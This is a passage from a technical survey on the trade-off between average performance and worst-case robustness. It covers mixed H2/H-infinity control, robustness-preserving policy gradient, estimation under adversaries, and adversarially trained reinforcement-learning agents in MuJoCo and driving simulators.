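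To get a controller that a computer can run, the method approximates the noise spectrum, rather than the controller itself, by a ratio of polynomials of fixed degree. A convex program determines whether a ratio of that degree can achieve a given accuracy. The controller's order is the plant's order plus the degree of the approximation. The approximation may push the peak slightly over the limit, so an engineer who needs a strict guarantee has to leave a margin or check the finished design.

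The theory is narrower than the problem statement. It covers only one channel and assumes that the controller knows the current and past disturbances exactly, which rules out noisy sensors. The algorithm handles a single disturbance signal, and its convergence proof covers only plants with one state. For larger plants, Malik and colleagues have numerical evidence that it converges exponentially fast.

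### Keeping the guarantee while a controller learns

Reinforcement learning usually finds a policy by repeatedly estimating which small change to the policy's parameters would improve the result, then making that change. Control theorists have studied this procedure, called policy gradient, on problems whose answers they already know. In LQR, the average cost goes to infinity as the gain approaches the edge of stability, so a search that always lowers the cost in small enough steps never reaches an unstable gain.

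Zhang and colleagues showed that the auxiliary cost in the mixed problem can stay finite up to the H-infinity limit. On the boat with $\gamma^2 = 4$, a gain of 0.577 puts the squared peak exactly at the limit, where the auxiliary cost is only 2.31. Just below that gain, the Riccati equation has no solution and the cost is undefined. In a larger plant, a step that lowers the cost may therefore take the controller out of the permitted set. If this happens while the controller is learning on a real system, the guarantee fails during operation.

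They proved that two search methods nonetheless stay inside the limit. One is natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to remove the effect of how often the closed loop visits different states. The other is the Gauss–Newton method, which also corrects for the curvature of the cost. Its full step has a simple form:

$$K_{\text{new}} = (R + B^\top \tilde P B)^{-1} B^\top \tilde P A, \qquad \tilde P = P + P(\gamma^2 I - P)^{-1}P$$

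This is the LQR gain formula with a larger matrix $\tilde P$, which includes the damage that the adversary would do under the current gain. On the boat with $\gamma^2 = 4$, a search can start at a gain of 0.6, where the squared peak is 3.78. The Riccati equation gives $P = 2$ and $\tilde P = 4$, so the next gain is $4/5$. The next two gains are 0.760 and 0.758, and the last is the central controller. The squared peaks for these three gains are 2.56, 2.73 and 2.74, all below the limit of 4.

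The proof depends on the direction of the step. Substituting the matrix $P$ that certifies the current gain into the Riccati condition for the next gain gives an inequality that holds, but not strictly. A small change to $P$ makes it strict, and the bounded real lemma then guarantees that the next gain meets the bound. For both methods, the argument requires only a limit on the step size, so neither needs a separate correction to bring the controller back within the bound. Zhang and colleagues also proved that both methods reach the global optimum of the auxiliary cost. Convergence can be slow at first, but under a mild extra condition it is much faster near the optimum.

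These results require the search to start from a controller that already satisfies the bound. The proof also assumes exact gradients, but a learning agent without a model has to estimate them from trial runs. Plain policy gradient is the easiest to estimate, but Zhang and colleagues could not show that it preserves the bound. Natural policy gradient preserves it but needs a matrix that they did not know how to estimate directly from trial runs. They therefore proposed learning through an equivalent game between the controller and the disturbance.

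Their global result covers one channel. Pai and colleagues extended part of it to two channels, proving that every stationary point of the auxiliary cost (a gain where the gradient is zero) is a global minimum. The proof uses Khargonekar and Rotea's change of variables. Because the problem is convex in $X$ and $Y$, a point with zero gradient in those variables must be optimal, and Pai and colleagues show that this carries over to the original gains. Earlier convex formulations used strict inequalities, which gave the right optimal value but did not cover every stationary point. A local search that converges inside the permitted set has therefore found a gain that minimizes the auxiliary cost. As in the boat example, that gain may still differ from the one that minimizes average cost.

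With two channels, a stationary point may not exist. Pai and colleagues give an example with a one-state plant that is stable on its own and a performance cost that counts only control effort, so the cost is lowest when the controller does nothing. The H-infinity limit in their example requires some feedback, so the cost keeps falling as the gain shrinks towards zero but never reaches a minimum. Loosening the limit from 1 to 2 permits zero gain, which then attains the minimum. They prove that a stationary point always exists once the limit is loose enough, and that with one channel there is always exactly one, under standard assumptions.

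The theorem also applies only to static state feedback, in which a fixed matrix multiplies a fully measured state. It does not cover the sensor-based controllers for which Doyle found vanishing margins. It describes the cost surface but does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will reach the minimum. Pai and colleagues tried a two-channel version of the Gauss–Newton step on their three-state example. It found the optimum with a limit of 18, cycled at 14, and left the permitted set at 6. On plants with gain matrices up to 90 by 90 and looser limits, it converged every time. On the largest, it took 0.6 seconds, compared with 90 seconds for the convex method.

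## How much average performance does a guarantee cost, and which systems pay most?

On the boat, the first cuts in the peak reduced average performance only slightly, but the last ones reduced it a lot. Larger plants show the same pattern, though how much average performance they lose under the strictest guarantee varies widely. Plants with weak actuators or poor sensors tend to lose the most, as do those in which disturbances build up easily.

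### An aircraft and a reactor

Malik and colleagues tested their exact mixed controller on two benchmark models, an aircraft with four states (AC17) and a chemical reactor with eight (REA4). The last two columns compare each design with the H2 design for the same plant.

| Plant | Design | H2 value | H-infinity value | Average, against H2 design | Peak, against H2 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
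| AC17 | H2 | 54.28 | 81.31 | – | – |
| AC17 | Mixed, limit 68 | 54.94 | 68 | +1.2% | −16.4% |
| AC17 | Mixed, limit 60 | 57.92 | 60 | +6.7% | −26.2% |
| AC17 | H-infinity | 58.94 | 58.94 | +8.6% | −27.5% |
| REA4 | H2 | 6.06 | 14.01 | – | – |
| REA4 | Mixed, limit 12 | 6.17 | 12 | +1.8% | −14.3% |
| REA4 | Mixed, limit 10 | 9.20 | 10 | +51.8% | −28.6% |
| REA4 | H-infinity | 9.94 | 9.94 | +64.0% | −29.1% |

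On both plants, lowering the peak by about 15 percent raises the average by less than 2 percent. The full guarantee raises the average by 9 percent on the aircraft and 64 percent on the reactor, although it lowers the peak by nearly the same proportion on each. The tradeoff is especially poor at the end of the reactor's curve, where tightening the limit from 10 to 9.94 lowers the peak by 0.6 percent and raises the average by 8 percent.

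The H-infinity design has the same value in both columns because its response is flat across frequencies, as it was on the boat. The full guarantee therefore raises the average from its lowest achievable value to the lowest achievable peak. This is an increase from 54.28 to 58.94 (9%) for the aircraft and from 6.06 to 9.94 (64%) for the reactor. An engineer can get both numbers from the two standard designs before attempting a mixed one.

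It is unclear whether the tabulated values are norms or squared norms. Malik and colleagues label them as norms, but their plots show the squared response levelling off at the same numbers. If the values are squares, the percentages above are changes in cost. If they are norms, the ratios must be squared to get costs. The cuts that sacrifice little average performance then raise cost by 2.4 percent on the aircraft and 3.7 percent on the reactor, while the full guarantees raise it by 18 and 169 percent. Under either reading, the full guarantees raise cost much more than those cuts do.

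In these benchmarks the controller knows each disturbance as it arrives, so the percentages may not carry over to a controller that learns of a disturbance only through its effect on the state. If the rower saw each push immediately, instead of one step late, LQR's average cost would fall from 1.618 to 0.618 and the H-infinity design's from 2 to 1. The full guarantee adds 0.382 in both cases, but that is 24 percent of the larger LQR cost and 62 percent of the smaller one.

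The exact controller has infinite order, but finite approximations performed almost as well on the aircraft and the reactor. With a limit of 60 on the aircraft, an approximation with ten internal variables had an H2 value of 57.92, the same as the exact controller to two decimals, and a peak of 60.07. A sixteen-variable controller for the reactor came equally close at a limit of 10.

### Noise and an adversary together

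Two benchmarks can't show which properties of a plant set the price. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, looked for a general answer. They borrowed the idea of adversarial training from work on classifiers and let noise and an adversary act on the plant at the same time:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t + \delta_t$$

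Here $w_t$ is white noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$ in every direction. The adversary, which already knows $w_t$, can use at most $\varepsilon$ average energy per step. The controller minimises the expected cost under both the noise and the adversary.

To solve this, they first replace the budget with a price of $\gamma^2$ per unit of energy. The best controller is then the central controller at level $\gamma$, and the worst disturbance has a formula:

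$$\delta_t = (\gamma^2 I - P)^{-1} P\,\big((A-BK)x_t + w_t\big)$$

The bracketed term on the right is the next state without the adversary. The adversary multiplies this term by a matrix, so with a single state variable it pushes further in the direction the state is already moving. A bisection then finds the penalty at which the adversary uses exactly its budget, $\varepsilon$. If it uses less, the penalty is too high.

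For the boat with $\gamma^2 = 10$, the central controller has a gain of $2/3$, and the adversary adds 20 percent to the position the boat is heading for. With noise of variance one, this takes an average energy of $1/21$, less than 5 percent of the noise's. The controller's average cost still rises by 52 percent, from 1.625 to 2.476, because the adversary never works against the noise. Under an adversary with the same budget, LQR's cost rises from 1.618 to 2.489. Compared with LQR, the robust gain therefore gives up 0.4 percent without the adversary and saves 0.5 percent with it, a fairly small benefit for what it gives up. With $\gamma^2 = 4$, where the adversary has about three-quarters of the noise's power, the central controller gives up 3.4 percent and saves 5 percent.

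Unlike LQR's gain, this controller's gain depends on the noise level. The adversary's perturbation grows with the noise it amplifies, so the design depends on the ratio of $\varepsilon$ to $\sigma_w^2$. If the noise increases while the adversary's budget stays the same, the best controller moves back towards LQR.

### Why the price falls with the fourth power of gamma

An exact formula gives the extra nominal cost of using any stabilising gain $K$ instead of the LQR gain $K_\star$:

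$$J(K) - J(K_\star) = \operatorname{trace}\Big(\Sigma_K\,(K-K_\star)^\top (R + B^\top P_\star B)(K-K_\star)\Big)$$

$\Sigma_K$ is the covariance of the state under $K$, and $P_\star$ is the LQR solution. The change in gain appears squared, and for large $\gamma$ the central controller's gain differs from LQR's by an amount proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so the extra cost shrinks as $\gamma^{-4}$. On the boat, the extra cost is 0.43 percent at $\gamma^2 = 10$ and 0.10 percent at $\gamma^2 = 20$, so doubling $\gamma^2$ cuts it by slightly more than a factor of four.

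Lee and colleagues proved bounds with this rate for plants of any size, once $\gamma$ is large enough. Leaving out most of the constants, they are

$$\sigma_w^2\,\gamma^{-4}\,\eta^2 \;\lesssim\; J(K_\gamma) - J(K_\star) \;\lesssim\; \sigma_w^2\,\gamma^{-4}\,\nu^{-1}$$

where $K_\gamma$ is the central controller's gain. The number $\nu$ measures how well the actuators can move the state, and $\eta$ measures how far disturbances can move it under LQR. Both come from a matrix known as a controllability gramian.

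### Weak actuators

The controllability gramian adds up the effect of the inputs over a number of steps:

$$W_\ell(A,B) = \sum_{t=0}^{\ell} A^t B B^\top (A^\top)^t$$

Moving the state from zero to $x$ in $\ell$ inputs takes at least $x^\top W_\ell^{-1} x$ of input energy. The actuators need a lot of energy to move the plant along an eigenvector of $W_\ell$ whose eigenvalue is small, and $\nu$ is the smallest eigenvalue.

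Lee and colleagues tested the bound on a plant with a position and a velocity. The input changes the velocity by $u_t$, and the position changes by $\rho$ times the velocity at each step. To move the position by one unit and stop, the controller applies an input of $1/\rho$ and then $-1/\rho$. This takes $2/\rho^2$ in energy, which is 2 when $\rho = 1$ and about 22 when $\rho = 0.3$. Lee and colleagues varied $\rho$ between 0.3 and 1.2 with an adversary's budget of 0.1. The gap between the LQR and robust designs widened steadily as $\rho$ fell. The costs didn't always fall as $\rho$ rose, because a larger $\rho$ also carries more of the disturbance from velocity into position.

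We can calculate the loss in average performance exactly for the boat. Suppose each unit of rowing effort moves it by $b$, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t + w_t$. LQR's average cost is then $\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1+4/b^2}\big)$, and the H-infinity optimum has a cost of $1 + 1/b^2$ at every frequency.

| Strength of the oar, $b$ | LQR average | H-infinity average | Price of full guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
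| 2 | 1.207 | 1.25 | +3.6% |
| 1 | 1.618 | 2 | +24% |
| 0.5 | 2.562 | 5 | +95% |
| 0.25 | 4.531 | 17 | +275% |

As the actuator gain $b$ shrinks, the H-infinity controller still cancels each disturbance in a single step. This takes an input proportional to $1/b$, so its cost grows as $1/b^2$. LQR spreads the correction over more steps as $b$ shrinks, so its cost grows only about as fast as $1/b$.

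Intermediate guarantees also add more cost when the actuator is weaker. At $\gamma^2 = 20$, the central controller's extra cost is 0.10 percent with $b = 1$ and 1.2 percent with $b = 0.5$. Much of that difference arises because the same $\gamma$ is stricter for the weaker boat, whose squared peak can't go below 5, compared with 2 for the stronger one. If the limit on each boat's squared peak is ten times its own minimum, the extra costs are 0.10 and 0.17 percent. A weak actuator therefore adds cost mainly by bringing a given guarantee closer to the minimum, where the extra cost rises steeply as the limit tightens.

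### Loops that disturbances can drive easily

The lower bound uses the same kind of sum, but with the disturbance as the input and LQR already in the loop:

$$W_\infty(A - BK_\star, I) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (A-BK_\star)^t\,\big((A-BK_\star)^\top\big)^t$$

Lee and colleagues call this the "disturbability gramian", and $\eta$ is its largest eigenvalue. The gramian equals the covariance of the state under white noise of unit strength, so an engineer who has analysed the LQR design already has it. A large eigenvalue means that disturbances in some direction accumulate faster than LQR removes them. An adversary can exploit this, so a controller that guards against the adversary needs a noticeably different gain. The formula for extra cost uses that difference in gain to give a lower bound on the extra cost.

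Neither bound reliably predicts how much average performance a guarantee sacrifices. The full lower bound also contains the smallest singular value of $A - BK_\star$. If LQR cancels the deviation in some direction in one step, that value is zero and the bound is uninformative. The upper bound contains products of many matrix norms and can be far too high. Both bounds require a large enough $\gamma$, and the upper bound doesn't cover the strictest guarantees, where the reactor's average cost rose sharply. The bounds are more useful for comparing plants, or for deciding whether a stronger actuator would reduce the average performance lost to robustness.

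### When the sensors show too little

A controller that has to estimate the state faces a matching problem. The observability gramian measures how much evidence a state leaves in the sensor readings:

$$W_o(N) = \sum_{t=0}^{N} (A^\top)^t\, C^\top C\, A^t$$

Here $C$ maps the state to the readings, and $x^\top W_o x$ is the total energy of the noise-free readings when the plant starts at $x$. In the position-and-velocity plant with a position sensor, the velocity appears only as a change of $\rho$ times its size between consecutive readings. To recover the velocity from two readings, the estimator has to divide their difference by $\rho$, which also divides any error in them by $\rho$, so with $\rho = 0.3$ the error more than triples.

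*Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise for an adversary that can add a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the record of sensor readings $y$. The estimator multiplies $y$ by a matrix $L$, so its error without the adversary is $e = x - Ly$, where $x$ is the true state. The adversary raises the expected squared error by at least $2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top e\|$, and by at most $2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top e\|$ plus $\varepsilon^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $L^\top L$. Large entries in $L$ make both terms large. Accurate estimates of a poorly observed plant require large entries, so the most accurate estimator for such a plant is also highly sensitive to the adversary's changes.

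In their later paper, Lee and colleagues compared the Kalman filter with a predictor built to withstand an adversary. When the adversary can disturb the state but not the sensors, their upper bound on the extra nominal error grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the observability gramian falls. In a one-state plant with $A = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 4$, where the adversary also disturbed the sensor, the extra error grew as the sensor became less sensitive. Their lower bound for this case followed the true value closely, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high.

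When a system has both noisy sensors and limited actuators, the two weaknesses worsen each other's effects. In the position-and-velocity plant, $\rho$ controls both how well the input moves the position and how well the sensor reveals the velocity. When Lee and colleagues lowered $\rho$ in a loop that needed an estimator, the trade-off became severe. The robust controller is also harder to find, because it is no longer the central controller and its control and estimation equations depend on each other. Their algorithm solves these equations in turn and works well in practice, but they have no proof that it converges.

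### Balancing a pole by camera

In their larger experiment, a controller balances a pole on a cart. The cart has mass 1, and the pole has mass 0.1 and length 1. A camera measures the horizontal position $h + \ell_0 \sin\theta$ of a point on the pole at distance $\ell_0$ from the cart, where $h$ is the cart's position and $\theta$ is the pole's angle. The task is harder when this point is closer to the cart, much as a broom is harder to balance while you watch your hand.

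Lee and colleagues first linearised the system around the upright position, with a time step of 0.04, and designed controllers for adversaries with budgets from 0 to 0.125. A given amount of robustness reduced average performance more when the camera's point was lower, in line with the theory.

They also ran the controllers on the original nonlinear pole, with the camera at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The only disturbance was random input noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, with no adversary. The robust controller, designed for a budget of 0.015, had a clearly lower average cost than LQG at all three points, and its advantage grew as the point moved down. A mixed H2/H-infinity controller with a peak limit of 20 did about as well as the robust one.

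LQG is optimal only for the linear model, and the real pole departs from that model as soon as it tilts. The robust design had some allowance for the difference because Lee and colleagues let its imaginary adversary disturb every state and the measurement. Robustness lowers average performance in the linear model, but on the real pole the robust design performed better than LQG.

Learned controllers face the same limits. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) describes pole-balancing experiments in which the controller gets its measurements from colour or depth images and its model from data. One method fitted a linear model, designed an H-infinity controller for it, and reached the best performance its type of model allowed within a few hundred data points. The largest tilt from which the controller could recover still shrank when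 the visible point on the pole was lower or the measurements were noisier, so more data would not have compensated for either problem.

### When the weather changes the sensor noise

A camera-based estimator can also fail because its noise has changed since training. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) study a vehicle that learns its camera's accuracy in clear weather and then drives in rain. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error of a linear filter, and fragility by how fast that error rises with the variance of the sensor noise. They prove that the lowest achievable fragility falls strictly as the permitted error rises from that of the Kalman filter to that of a filter that ignores the sensor. No filter can therefore be more robust than the Kalman filter without being less accurate.

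They also found the best filter for each balance. Rearranging their formula shows that it is a Kalman filter designed for a noisier sensor than the real one. If the true noise covariance is $R$, the filter assumes $R + I/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a parameter in the formula. Loop transfer recovery instead assumes a sensor that is less noisy than the real one. A single adjustment can't guard against both a wrong plant model and a bad sensor, because the first calls for relying more on the sensor and the second for relying more on the model.

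In their vehicle example, the noise variance is 0.1 in clear weather and 2.5 in bad conditions, and the robust filter has $\lambda = 0.307$, which amounts to assuming a variance of 3.36. They plot how well a controller with each filter follows a path. The Kalman version is better in nominal conditions and the robust one is better in bad conditions. The filters' mean squared errors, added over position and velocity, follow from the same settings:

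| Filter | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman, designed for 0.1 | 0.55 | 5.12 |
| Robust, in effect designed for 3.36 | 1.25 | 3.14 |

Compared with the Kalman filter, the robust filter more than doubles the error in clear weather and cuts it by 39 percent in bad weather. The two filters have equal error at a noise variance of about 0.73, roughly seven times the nominal level. The Kalman filter is the better choice for a vehicle that rarely encounters that much noise.

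The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, but Al Makdah and colleagues found the same ordering with non-Gaussian camera errors from a driving simulator. Of the six filters they tested, the one that was most accurate in clear weather lost the largest share of its accuracy in rain. Their measure of robustness covers only the average effect of increased sensor noise, so a filter that ignores its sensor altogether gets a perfect score. Such a filter would do badly against the adversaries of Lee and colleagues, which can also push the vehicle itself.

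### Two aircraft

Lee and colleagues' 2022 paper also compares four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal motion, which covers its speed and pitch. With ordinary noise, the H2 controller had the lowest average cost and the adversarially robust one came close. The robust controller performed best against the worst-case adversary it was designed for. A third test is more informative because no controller was designed for it. The mean of the noise drifted slowly up and down, with each cycle lasting about 630 steps. The robust controller again had the lowest cost, ahead of the H2, H-infinity and mixed designs. On the boat, LQR is also weakest against slow pushes. Real wind has slow components, so testing with white noise may make an average-optimal design look better than it would be in practice.

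All these losses in average performance are measured with the H2 norm, which is useful only if it tracks what the engineer cares about. Decker (1994), in *Flight Control Design using Mixed H2/μ Optimization*, found a mismatch between the two while designing a controller for the sideways and turning motion of the VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force used as an in-flight simulator. The H2 part of the design was meant to limit the effect of wind gusts and sensor noise. For robustness, he used the structured singular value, μ, which extends the H-infinity test to several separate model errors at once.

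Decker evaluated his first mixed controller and found it deficient. He corrected the H2 part of the problem, but the second design had another deficiency, and only the third was acceptable. He concluded that the H2 norm did not accurately represent the outputs of interest, and he found a suitable controller only after splitting the norm into its parts.

The squared norm can hide a large loss in one output because it sums over all of them. Suppose one output contributes 100 to the sum and another contributes 1. A robust design that raises the total by 2 percent could put the whole increase on the smaller contribution, roughly tripling it. If that output is the sideways acceleration the pilot feels, the 2 percent figure understates the loss in performance.

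## What happens to nominal reward when agents train against an adversary that pushes them or alters their actions?

A walking robot's dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, so the linear formula for the worst disturbance does not apply. Researchers instead train a second agent to find harmful disturbances. Agents trained against this adversary can gain or lose nominal reward, even on the same task.

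### Training two agents in turn

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that much of the later work builds on, usually shortened to RARL. They call the agent that learns the task the protagonist. At each step both agents observe the state $s_t$, the protagonist picks an action $a_t$, the adversary picks a force $\delta_t$, and the simulator applies both. The protagonist receives the task's reward and the adversary receives the negative of it, so the two policies $\mu$ and $\nu$ play the game

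$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, \delta_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \mu(s_t),\quad \delta_t \sim \nu(s_t).$$

Solving this game exactly would take far too much computation for a walking robot, so RARL freezes the adversary while it improves the protagonist for some rounds of trial runs, then freezes the protagonist while it improves the adversary, and repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes. Both agents learn with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change a policy. The baseline is TRPO alone, which is equivalent to RARL with an adversary of zero strength.

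The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In InvertedPendulum, the adversary pushes the centre of a pole balanced on a cart. It pushes the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a plane. In the other three tasks, it pushes both feet of the two-legged Walker2d, the single foot of Hopper, or the middle of Swimmer, a three-link body in thick fluid. Very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can stop the agent from ever succeeding.

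The adversary learned forces that make physical sense. If the cart is still and the pole is tilting, the adversary pushes the pole further over, much as the worst disturbance in the linear problem pushes the state further in the direction it is already heading. If the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up to stay under the pole and may run out of track.

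Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, each with a different random seed. For each method, the table gives the best policy's reward without disturbances and its standard deviation.

| Task | TRPO | RARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2 | 3590 ± 7 | −0.7% |
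| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |

Averaged over all 50 seeds, RARL scored higher than TRPO on all four locomotion tasks, including Hopper and Swimmer, where its best policy was slightly worse than TRPO's. On Hopper its results also varied much less from seed to seed. The average and best-policy comparisons can disagree because many ordinary training runs on such tasks end badly. Pinto and colleagues report that only a small fraction of runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk. On Hopper in nominal conditions, RARL therefore offers no gain to an engineer who can train 50 policies and keep the best one, but it probably helps an engineer who can train only one.

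"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) tested robustness by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it. The RARL policies performed better both under these attacks and when mass and friction differed from their training values.

### Replacing or blending the action

RARL needs a simulator that can apply forces to chosen body parts. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's own actions instead, and set its strength with a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the replacement version, the adversary's action $\bar a_t$ takes the place of the agent's with probability $\alpha$ at each step, which resembles an occasional shove. In the blending version, the system always executes a mixture,

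$$(1-\alpha)\,a_t + \alpha\,\bar a_t,$$

which resembles a steady pull, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than the designer thought.

With replacement, only one player's action takes effect at each step, so neither player gains by being unpredictable. Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal for the agent in this case. With blending, both actions take effect at once, and the agent may do better by randomising. Tessler and colleagues used deterministic policies for both versions, so their algorithm is a heuristic for blending.

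Blending can change the agent even if the adversary does nothing, because it weakens the agent's actions during training. In the boat example from the earlier sections, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and an idle adversary, only 90 percent of each stroke reaches the boat, so the agent compensates by learning a gain of $0.618/0.9 = 0.687$. If its actions then take effect at full strength in the test, its average cost is 0.8 percent higher than LQR's and its squared peak gain is 14 percent lower. Some of the robustness from blending may therefore come from training with a weakened actuator.

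Tessler and colleagues built both versions on DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions. They tuned the settings on Hopper, with five seeds per setting. Replacement worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse on either side, while blending showed no clear pattern. They then used $\alpha = 0.1$ on the other MuJoCo tasks without retuning.

Without perturbation, both versions earned more than ordinary DDPG on most of those tasks. They also did better when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, but random actions are a much milder test than an adversary, so this comparison is weak evidence about the worst case. On InvertedPendulum, the replacement version did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings chosen on Hopper may not suit this task, or that an adversary with too much control prevents the agent from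 learning to balance the pole.

### One adversary or several

An agent trained against a single adversary can also overfit to that adversary's behavior. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east in a wind that the adversary controls. If the wind always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. When the adversary is removed, the robot still leans and may fall over. It is also unprepared for wind from the south, which the adversary could equally have produced.

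One remedy is to train the agent against a population of adversaries with different random starting weights. Each adversary adds its action to the agent's, within a quarter of the agent's range. The algorithm picks one adversary at random before each run and updates each adversary only on the runs it took part in. If the agent learns to cancel one adversary's pushes, another can gain by pushing the other way.

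The experiments compared training with zero, one, three and five adversaries over ten seeds. The next table gives the mean reward over a grid of changed masses and friction values, with no adversary acting, and how much that reward differs from ordinary training.

| Task | None | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1182 | 1094 (−7.4%) | 2039 (+72.6%) | 2021 (+71%) |
| HalfCheetah | 5659 | 5593 (−1.2%) | 5912 (+4.5%) | 6323 (+11.7%) |
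| Ant | 6336 | 6349 (+0.2%) | 6432 (+1.5%) | 6438 (+1.6%) |

These figures are not nominal rewards. For HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, the grid multiplied friction by 0.1 to 0.9, so it never included the standard value. The figures do show that training against one adversary did not improve robustness to these changes and slightly reduced it on Hopper. In separate tests that gave different body parts different friction, one adversary nearly doubled Hopper's reward, from 472 to 913, and three raised it to 1598. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that RARL did better with one adversary because Pinto and colleagues had chosen by hand where the adversary pushed.

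When adversaries were swapped between training runs, agents trained against one adversary did well against the one they trained with but very badly against those from other seeds, whereas agents trained against three held up against all of them. Reward under attack at the end of training can therefore be badly misleading, because it measures the agent against the opponent it has already adapted to.

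Domain randomisation, which trains agents on randomly varied simulators, needs no adversary but can also lower reward. It gave the highest Hopper score on the same grid, 2662, but cut HalfCheetah's to 3864, 32 percent below ordinary training, even though the agent had trained on exactly the range of masses and frictions in the test. The agent had learned to do well at low friction but lost more everywhere else. *PACE* (2026), a paper on legged robots, also warns that domain randomisation may trade tracking accuracy in particular conditions against overall performance.

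### Missed goals and avoided crashes

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) shows a clear loss of nominal reward. The agent steers a small simulated robot to one randomly placed goal after another, while the adversary perturbs the agent's actions to steer the robot to a different target.

Training an agent from scratch against the adversary failed, whether the adversary was still learning or already trained. Training the agent normally first and then continuing its training under attack worked. This retraining raised the number of goals the agent reached under attack from 0.96 to 5.72 per 1,000-step episode. Without an attack, the number fell from 11.5 to 9.44, a loss of 18 percent. The standard deviations are wide, at 1.97 and 3.21, but the loss was 18 or 19 percent at all three goal spacings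 tested. A shortage of training can't explain the loss, because the retrained agents had more training than the originals. Only agents that the adversary had been able to divert were retrained, which makes the gain under attack look larger than it would for a typical agent.

The agents that resisted best often commanded the largest action allowed, in one direction or the other, and successful retraining made agents do this more often. Vinitsky and colleagues point to a loophole that could produce such behaviour. If a simulator limits the sum of the action and the perturbation to the allowed range, an agent already at the limit can cancel part of the adversary's push, so they limited the two separately. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues warn that controllers that switch between extremes wear out real machinery. A count of goals reached doesn't include this wear, so the 18 percent may understate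 the drawbacks of the robustness on a physical robot.

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite nominal effect in a driving simulator. The agent drives a race car from camera images, and the adversary controls the car for one step after every ten of the agent's. The adversary joins only after 550,000 training steps, because in earlier trials an adversary present from the start kept the agent from earning any reward. Some agents are also risk-averse. They estimate the value of each action with ten network branches and lower an action's score when the estimates disagree.

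The table gives the average crash penalty per episode, where lower is better. All five agents use the ten-branch network.

| Training | No interference | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Random interference | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| Adversary | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Random interference, risk-averse | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| Adversary, risk-averse | 0.08 | 0.1 |

Training against the adversary cut the penalty in undisturbed driving by two-thirds, but training with random interference cut it by almost nine-tenths. The nominal gain therefore did not require the adversary, which made a large difference only when another adversary took control of the car. The penalty is only part of nominal reward, since it covers only crashes, which a car can also avoid by driving slowly.

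### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) retested RARL and both action-robust methods with 20 seeds each, measuring cost instead of reward, so lower is better. On a single pendulum with no disturbance, RARL had a cost of 0.59 and ordinary DDPG 0.61. RARL had also tied with its baseline in 2017. Replacement with $\alpha = 0.1$ had a cost of 4.24 and blending 8.17, roughly seven and thirteen times DDPG's. This fits the failure Tessler and colleagues reported on the same kind of task.

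In Lee and Lee's tests with a constant sideways push, replacement and blending lost nominal performance without becoming more robust. At the largest push, DDPG's cost was 28.8, compared with 43.3 for replacement and 34.7 for blending. Both methods were worse than DDPG with and without the push, so neither is on the Pareto front for those two measures. A constant push is not the worst case, so either method might still do better against a learned adversary.

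Lee and Lee's own method, CoDRA, changes what the adversary tries to achieve. In RARL, the adversary gains whenever the protagonist does worse, so it has every reason to use as much force as it is allowed. CoDRA divides the total cost $C$ by the total squared force $D$ and has the adversary maximise $\log C - \log D$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla C}{C} - \frac{\nabla D}{D},$$

so the adversary gains from more force only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared force does. In a linear system with no other disturbance, doubling the force quadruples both $C$ and $D$ and leaves the ratio unchanged, so only the pattern of the force matters. The largest possible ratio is then the squared H-infinity norm. CoDRA gives no such guarantee, because its adversary is a neural network that may miss the worst pattern.

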